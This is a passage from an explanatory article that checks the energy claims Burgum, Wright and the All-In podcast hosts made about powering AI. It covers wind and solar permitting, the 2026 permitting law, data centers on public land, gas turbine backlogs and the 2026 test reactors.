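Burgum said in April that the new fast-track permits would not cover intermittent sources. Eight days before the summit, his department issued a memorandum that put nearly all wind and solar projects needing its approval through a new multi-step review. On August 1, nine days after the summit, he signed an order requiring officials to consider how much energy a project produces relative to the land it uses.

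The U.S. Department of the Interior said in *Secretary Burgum Announces Order to Rein In Environmentally Damaging Wind and Solar* (2025) that the order was meant to get the most energy with the least environmental damage. Wind and solar farms need more land than a gas or nuclear plant, but ranchers can graze cattle between wind turbines, and the wells and pipelines that supply a gas plant also take up land.

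The July memorandum affects projects well beyond federal land, because a project on a private farm may still need a federal permit if it affects a wetland. *Over US $121 billion in renewable investment at risk*, from the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, estimates that permitting changes and withdrawn federal funding helped cancel or stall 7 GW of projects on federal land in 2025. It counts another 12 GW on federal land and 80 GW on private land as exposed to heavier scrutiny. These projects are at risk of delay, but many may still open. Wood Mackenzie also attributes some of the cancellations to supply problems and tighter financing.

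This damage follows from Burgum's argument about permits and capital. Solar developers who start now do not know whether they will have "a partially built stranded asset" in a few years, according to PV Tech's *Federal permitting uncertainty threatens US solar deployment*. Wind and solar investors faced this risk from the administration Burgum was serving in. In May 2025 he worried about the same risk for mines and suggested government-backed insurance for investors, because "the next administration may use an EO [executive order] to wipe out your mine".

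The courts have mostly sided with the developers so far:

- In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked restrictions and extra reviews for wind and solar, and found them likely unlawful.
- In June a judge refused to end a lawsuit over the wind and solar policies and again found that developers were likely to win, as Farah (2026), in *Court rejects Trump bid to end lawsuit over solar and wind policies*, reported.
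- That month Interior also dropped its appeal of a ruling against the administration's pause on new wind approvals, according to Farah and Clark (2026), in *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*.
- In August a judge in Oregon ordered the Pentagon to complete its stalled reviews of onshore wind projects, as Tamborrino (2026), in *Judge orders Pentagon to restart stalled wind project reviews*, reported.

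Some of these rulings are preliminary, and the administration could still win those cases. "No, we are not ideological," Burgum said in Bismarck. "We're for affordable, we're for reliable, we're for secure." Wright told the July audience that he was in favor of solar and just didn't want taxpayers to pay for it. Ending subsidies would meet that objection, but extra reviews delay a solar farm even if investors pay for all of it.

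Wright's description is accurate for gas and nuclear power, but not for wind, solar or coal. The Energy Department has ordered coal plants to stay open after their owners decided to close them. Burgum complained that the government under Biden would hold up a permit for a whole presidential term because officials were "ideologically opposed", and wind developers now make much the same complaint about his department.

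### The 2026 permitting law

Congress has since passed much of what Burgum wanted. The Senate approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act 62 to 33 in November 2026 (Chastain, 2026, *Senate Passes Permitting Reform Bill, Sending It to the House*). The bill cleared Congress on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later at the Interior Department's headquarters.

The law changes permitting requirements under four environmental statutes and expands federal authority over interstate power lines, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents will have 150 days to sue over an energy project, down from five years. If these provisions work, they will ease the transmission problem that Burgum advises co-location to avoid.

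*Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026) reported that clean-energy and fossil-fuel advocates both backed the bill, while many environmental groups warned of disaster. Supporters disagree about what it should help build. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of its four main authors, wants more renewable projects, but in September he was still asking how the bill would stop the administration from blocking them. A short deadline for lawsuits protects a wind farm only after it has a permit, so it doesn't help if an agency refuses to issue one.

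The administration says the law will unlock $1.5 trillion in new energy investment. That matches the top of McKinsey's range, which covers all eight sectors and includes projects companies have already proposed. If the figure comes from there, calling it "new energy investment" is inaccurate.

### Earning more from federal land

Burgum also wants the government to earn much more from what it owns, which he calls "America's balance sheet". Interior manages about 500 million acres of land, 700 million acres of underground minerals and more than 2 billion acres offshore. Burgum told Friedberg that everyone knows the national debt but nobody has added up the assets. He asked Friedberg to suppose they are worth $100 trillion. A poor return of 1 percent would then bring in $1 trillion a year, about 45 times the $22 billion Interior collected the year before.

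The $100 trillion figure is a guess, as Burgum more or less admitted. He said the government had no revenue target because it didn't yet know what it owned, and he wants the US Geological Survey to map those assets. Mapping is a reasonable first step, but the usual royalties couldn't raise $1 trillion a year. Companies generally pay a royalty of one-eighth on oil and gas from new onshore leases. For the government to collect $1 trillion a year at that rate, companies would have to sell $8 trillion worth of federal oil and gas annually, equal to about a quarter of US GDP. Much of the land also earns little because Congress set it aside for parks and wildlife.

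### Data centers on public land

Data centers are a new way for the government to earn money from federal land. Wright told the July audience that his department had offered developers 16 of its sites, along with quick permits and help building power plants next to them, and had received 300 responses. Interior's plans are much larger. A federal report found that 91.3 million acres of public land, an area nearly the size of Montana, could be used for data centers, according to Olalde (2026), in *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*, an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. Recent large data centers take up very roughly 1,000 acres per gigawatt, so 100 GW of them would need about 0.1 percent of that land. The country already had enough space for data centers, so public land is useful mainly because one landlord controls so much of it and can approve projects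 quickly.

That speed worries critics. The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposes the plans, accuses Burgum of treating them as too urgent for normal permitting in *Doug Burgum wants to build data centers on public lands* (2026). In August 2026, the news site Heatmap reported on what officials in Boulder City, Nevada, believed was the first approval of a major data center on federal land. One critic told Heatmap that it was irresponsible, and arguably illegal, for Interior's Bureau of Land Management to decline to examine the data center's impacts.

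Olalde's November 2026 report also described Burgum's own stake in AI. Much of his wealth is in Arthur Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, and between $18.1 million and $64.4 million of it is in AI companies. He made between $2.5 million and $15.1 million in 2025 from selling AI investments. Before taking office, he agreed to resign his positions at Arthur, but he kept his financial interest.

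An Interior spokesperson told ProPublica that Burgum has met his ethics and disclosure obligations, and called any suggestion that his investments drive his decisions "false and completely unsupported". Olalde's report doesn't show that they do. The estimate of his AI holdings comes from Save Our Parks, an advocacy group that classified the companies by their marketing materials. In 2026, many software companies advertised themselves as AI companies. A software company also gains much less from a data center in the desert than a chipmaker or a builder does. Still, Burgum is deciding how much public land to offer an industry in which he has at least $18 million invested, and he could have sold those investments before he started.

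## How the hosts and the tech investors responded

The All-In hosts asked Burgum and Wright what to build and how soon, but hardly questioned whether AI needs far more electricity. There was little disagreement in May, because Friedberg made much of the argument himself.

### Friedberg's own case for more energy

Friedberg expected half of his potential audience to tune out of a conversation about gas because they consider the industry evil. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he answered them by claiming that a country's GDP per person rises in a straight line with the energy it produces. This is roughly true of the energy countries use, but they don't have to produce it themselves. Japan, for example, is rich and imports most of its supply. The link is also weaker in countries that are already rich. The United States used about as much energy in 2024 as in 2000, while its economy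 grew by around two thirds.

He also suggested that Americans have become too comfortable to accept risk, citing the public reaction to self-driving cars. Burgum thought people were just inconsistent, since they ignore about 100 road deaths a day but fear nuclear power. He said that falling vending machines had killed 37 people in the United States and, wrongly, that nuclear power had killed none. An Army test reactor in Idaho killed three operators in 1961, and a burst steam pipe at a Virginia nuclear plant killed four workers in 1986. His broader point still holds, because nuclear power is far safer than driving.

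Friedberg asked whether regulation was the only obstacle, whether Burgum needed Congress and how he would protect the environment. But he didn't dispute any of Burgum's figures on coal, Spain or Germany, and he made a mistake of his own by saying that China had several hundred reactors under construction, when it had around 30.

He ended by saying it was "fantastic" to have someone with Burgum's perspective in the administration. Burgum returned the compliment and told him that All-In was influencing policy.

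### Calacanis and Wright on solar power

The only real argument in the July session was between Calacanis and Wright, and Burgum did not take part. Calacanis asked why the administration was so against solar when it was the cheapest thing to install and batteries could make it reliable. Wright replied that he wasn't against it, but that all the batteries in the United States could store only "five minutes of power".

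That figure is low, but not absurdly low. The country uses about 470 GW on average, so five minutes of supply is about 40 GWh. Large American batteries could hold roughly twice that in mid-2025. At peak summer demand, they would have lasted six or seven minutes.

The bigger problem is that nobody expects batteries to power the whole country alone. They mostly store solar power in the afternoon and release it in the evening, while other plants keep running. On some spring evenings in 2025, California's batteries supplied close to 10 GW, around a third of demand on the state's grid at that moment.

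Calacanis then said that solar had supplied most of the power on many days in California and Texas, which was also an exaggeration. Solar often supplies more than half of California's power around midday in spring, but not over a full 24 hours, and its share in Texas is smaller.

Wright answered that the hours of highest demand are the ones that matter. In PJM, he said, wind, solar and batteries had delivered only 3 percent at that year's peak. When he repeated the point in September, he tied it to the cold spell around Inauguration Day in January. PJM set a winter record of about 144 GW that week, but demand reached about 160 GW a month before the summit, on a hot June afternoon when solar panels were still producing. Wind and solar supplied only 6 or 7 percent of PJM's electricity in 2024, so a low share at the peak partly reflects how little of either PJM has.

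Wright said that wind and solar made up 35 percent of Texas's generating capacity but 8 percent of the power delivered at peak demand, which he said comes in cold weather. The 8 percent figure is plausible for a still winter morning before sunrise. But the state set its demand record, about 85.5 GW, in August 2023, and its winter record is about 80.5 GW.

Calacanis, who lives in Texas, objected that Wright was talking about two weeks of the year. Wright said those were the two weeks that matter, and that more than 200 people had died in Winter Storm Uri in 2021 (the state counted 246). However, a federal inquiry found that gas plants made up more than half of the generating units that failed in that storm, often because the cold had frozen equipment or cut off their fuel. Uri is therefore a good reason to winterize a grid, but it does little to support choosing gas over solar.

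PJM's ratings are a better test than either man's examples. The grid operator estimates how much it can rely on each kind of plant during the hours when it is most likely to run short of power. For the year starting in June 2026, it counted 1 GW of solar panels that follow the sun as about 110 MW, 1 GW of onshore wind as 410 MW and 1 GW of four-hour batteries as 500 MW. It counted an efficient 1 GW gas plant as 740 MW, because gas plants fail too. Wright was right about solar on its own, but he understated how much wind and batteries can contribute.

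Calacanis was right about cost per unit of energy. The investment bank Lazard estimated in June 2025 that power from a new large solar farm cost $38 to $78 per megawatt-hour without subsidies, compared with $48 to $109 for an efficient gas plant and $71 to $173 for coal. Wright said the cost of the whole system is what counts, but he gave no estimate of it. His point is also fair, because a grid with a lot of solar needs other power at night, which adds to the cost. Speak's transcript shows that Palihapitiya steered the conversation back to AI after about a minute and a half. When Calacanis later asked Wright to confirm that solar is cheaper than coal, Friedberg moved on to nuclear power.

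Developers' plans mostly fit Calacanis's position. Early in 2026 the US Energy Information Administration reported that developers planned to add about 43 GW of solar and 24 GW of batteries that year, compared with about 6 GW of gas. Texas was due to get about half of the batteries.

### The wait for gas turbines

Palihapitiya's question about turbines was the most practical of the session, because he needed some for his data center in Arizona. He said other buyers were purchasing entire gas plants and shipping them to their sites. Burgum described the council's efforts to get manufacturers to expand, but he didn't say when more turbines would arrive.

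The shortage has since worsened. GE Vernova, one of the world's three big makers of large gas turbines, had a backlog of about 55 GW at the time of the summit. By the end of June 2026 the backlog was 116 GW, up from 100 GW three months earlier, according to Martucci (2026), *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. By then the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Its total order book, which covers much more than turbines, had reached $197 billion by the end of September, according to ServerNews (2026), *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*.

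Burgum was right that the manufacturers had underestimated demand, but the backlog weakens his claim that gas is the fastest way to get more electricity. In July 2025 he set nuclear power aside because it would not help within 24 months, but a large gas turbine ordered from GE Vernova that day would almost certainly have taken longer than that too. Gas is still quick for companies that already have a place in the queue. Others can buy smaller turbines or engines sooner, but these usually burn more fuel for the same power. GE Vernova could probably deliver wind turbines sooner than large gas turbines, but Martucci reports that its wind orders fell sharply because of weak American demand.

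Gas plants have also become more expensive. The head of NextEra Energy, which builds both gas and renewable plants, said in March 2025 that a gas plant that cost $785 per kilowatt in 2022 would now cost $2,400. At that price, a 1 GW plant costs $2.4 billion, about a tenth of the $25 billion Palihapitiya expected to spend on his data center. It would be easier for him to pay this than to leave the data center idle for several years. Utilities compete for the same turbines and pass the cost on to their customers, so the higher price will affect households more than AI companies.

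### The test reactors that started up

Friedberg's main interest was nuclear power. He called China's pebble-bed reactor, which runs on fuel packed into balls, probably the most elegant energy system ever designed. He complained that America was making no effort to build fourth-generation reactors, which mostly use coolants other than ordinary water, such as helium, liquid sodium or molten salt.

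The claim of "no effort" was wrong. TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, had begun work on a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming in 2024, and Kairos Power was building a test reactor in Tennessee. Burgum pointed to four executive orders on nuclear power that Trump had signed and to nearly a dozen startups with new venture capital.

Wright made a promise that can be checked. He said three fourth-generation reactors would be "critical" at Idaho National Laboratory by the following summer. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself. World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026) describes the program behind the promise, in which the Energy Department authorizes test reactors itself in order to speed up construction. Five had started by early August 2026:

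| Reactor | Company | Location | First critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares | Idaho National Laboratory | early June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Utah | June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | around July 1 |
| Critical Test Reactor | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | July 4 |
| Groves | Oklo | Lockhart, Texas | by August 6 |

The Department of Energy (2026) celebrated beating its target of three reactors by July 4. Wright had also said the reactors would be in Idaho, and three were. In *Deployable Energy’s Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL*, Patel (2026) placed the third reactor there, and in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, Patel (2026) reported the first reactor on private land.

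Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in less than eight months, which is fast. But its reactor ran at zero power, so it produced almost no heat and no electricity. The Antares reactor also ran at zero power, according to the Department of Energy, as did Valar's, according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026). In September 2025 Wright had told the All-In hosts that the first reactor would not sell power to the grid but would demonstrate that it could, which a zero-power test doesn't do.

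Aalo plans a 10 MW reactor to power a data center on the same site in 2027. Palihapitiya would need 100 of them for his project. *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* (Patel, 2026) reports that the electricity-producing version of Antares's reactor was still under Energy Department review in October 2026. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) cites experts who say small reactors could be years away from supplying a meaningful amount of power. This fits Burgum's view that they are a technology for the 2030s.

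### Burgum on jobs

Garrett, the Hill and Valley co-founder, asked how many jobs the building boom would create and suggested that factories and nuclear projects usually produce ten indirect jobs for each direct one. Burgum gave no total but predicted a huge increase in skilled trades work. He said people could skip college and start at $120,000 a year in North Dakota.

That is possible with overtime on a busy site, but the median American electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024. A multiplier of ten is much higher than most economic studies find. A large data center can employ thousands of people during construction but often only a few hundred afterwards, so the number of lasting jobs depends on whether companies keep building. Friedberg was just as confident earlier that day. He told the audience that AI was "not destroying jobs" and that the media had created a false narrative, Goldman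 reported.

### Wright's return in September

Wright returned without Burgum for the All-In Summit in September 2025, and the hosts disagreed more openly with him and with each other. All-In Podcast's *Energy Secretary Chris Wright on the Future of American Energy* begins with Friedberg teasing Calacanis for turning the July panel into a debate about batteries. Calacanis then reopened the debate, saying that China was installing two to three times as much solar per person as America while building 33 reactors, and asked Wright what China understood that he didn't.

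Wright replied that wind and solar were still a very small part of China's energy, and offered to bet that solar would never reach 10 percent of the world's energy, even in fifty years. His main reason was that electricity delivers only about 20 percent of the energy people use, so even a planet covered in panels could not supply the rest. That holds only if the 20 percent stays fixed, but it rises whenever someone replaces a gasoline car or a gas furnace with an electric one. His argument also has little bearing on AI, because data centers run entirely on electricity.

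Wright also gave an example that counts against Burgum's claim that only round-the-clock plants will do. He said the United Arab Emirates was building solar panels and batteries to supply a steady 1 GW. The developer, Masdar, plans about 5 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries for around $6 billion. Wright attributed the project to strong sun and cheap labor. A similar plant would cost more in Arizona, which has strong sun but more expensive labor. It would also cost more to build than a gas plant, but would need no turbine or fuel.

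Friedberg said critics argue that gas is worse than coal if even 1 percent leaks, because methane traps roughly 80 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. He hadn't raised this objection with Burgum at the gas terminal. The ratio is right over twenty years, but many estimates put the leakage rate at which gas becomes worse than coal nearer 3 percent. Wright didn't address leaks. He said climate change was real but not close to being one of the world's ten biggest problems. In July he had said it was not in the top five.

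Friedberg said a gigawatt nuclear plant turns $12,000 of uranium into as much as $4 million of electricity each day, and asked why building one costs billions. His fuel figure is about twenty times too low. A plant that size splits only about 3 kg of uranium a day, but operators must load about 60 kg of enriched fuel for each day of operation, which costs around $240,000 at the price he gave. Fuel is still a small part of the cost, as he argued, and construction accounts for most of it. Palihapitiya found the subject boring and thought nuclear was too small to matter.

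Palihapitiya said he agreed with Wright, but his own plan was quite different. He expects America's largest utility eventually to be a network of homeowners with solar panels and batteries. He thinks cheaper generation won't help households much, because so much of their bill pays for delivery. He said he was in the solar and storage business and was glad to see subsidies end, because they had kept bad competitors alive.

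Palihapitiya also asked Wright why electricity prices were rising, and Wright blamed wind and solar. He said the federal government paid wind farms 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to save gas worth about 2 cents in Texas. Even if those numbers are right, taxpayers fund that subsidy, so it doesn't raise electricity bills directly. Wright also said that wind and solar need new transmission lines, which customers do pay for.

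Sacks asked how to power data centers without raising residential rates. Wright said the problem would keep getting worse, but he proposed a sensible short-term fix. He said the grid has spare capacity 98 percent of the time, so the government should let backup generators run the rest of the time and relax limits on how many hours existing gas turbines may run. This requires no new turbines, but diesel generators pollute the air near people's homes. Calacanis concluded that consumers' costs would not rise, though Wright had not promised that.

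### The podcast's influence on policy

The press treated the July summit mainly as a political event. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, called the summit a "victory lap" for people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and wrote that the administration's agenda had sidelined AI ethics and safety researchers. Neither of her two articles about the day discusses Burgum and Wright's session.

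Burgum's remark that All-In was influencing policy was partly flattery, but later events support it on AI regulation. Basu reported in September 2026 that the White House had considered reviewing the most advanced AI models before release, after a powerful model from Anthropic alarmed officials that May. Trump weakened the plan for a 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders objected that it could slow American companies while China raced ahead. Basu also listed Palihapitiya as a possible candidate for a new job as Trump's AI czar. A White House spokesperson said that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his openness to tech leaders had widened America's lead.

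There is much less reason to think the podcast changed energy policy. Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day in office and created Burgum's council the next month, before either conversation. Burgum had already made the same case about AI and electricity at his Senate hearing in January 2025.

The hosts' reactions are also weak evidence of what tech investors in general think. Sacks was a government official in July, and Palihapitiya had a data center to power and solar equipment to sell. Calacanis, who often criticizes Trump, asked the hardest questions. The audience had come to celebrate the president's AI plan, so its applause is poor evidence of what the podcast's listeners think, let alone the public.

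### Other tech investors and companies

Tech leaders outside the show were not replying to Burgum, but they have mostly agreed with him that electricity is short and have been open to a wider range of energy sources. Eric Schmidt, the investor and former head of Google, told a House committee in April 2025 that AI needed energy of every kind, renewable or not. In October 2025 OpenAI urged the government to help add 100 GW of capacity a year, and warned that China had added 429 GW in 2024 compared with 51 GW in the United States. Elon Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that electricity was the main limit on AI, but he wanted to meet the need largely with solar power and complained about tariffs on panels.

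Some of the largest spending is going to gas, as Burgum predicted. Heatmap News' *How to Understand America’s Gigantic Natural Gas Buildout* (2026) reported that Amazon was behind a planned 7.6 GW gas plant in Texas, which would be the largest power plant of any kind in the country. Companies often shrink or cancel projects on this scale, and a plant that size would need to avoid delays in turbine deliveries for several years.
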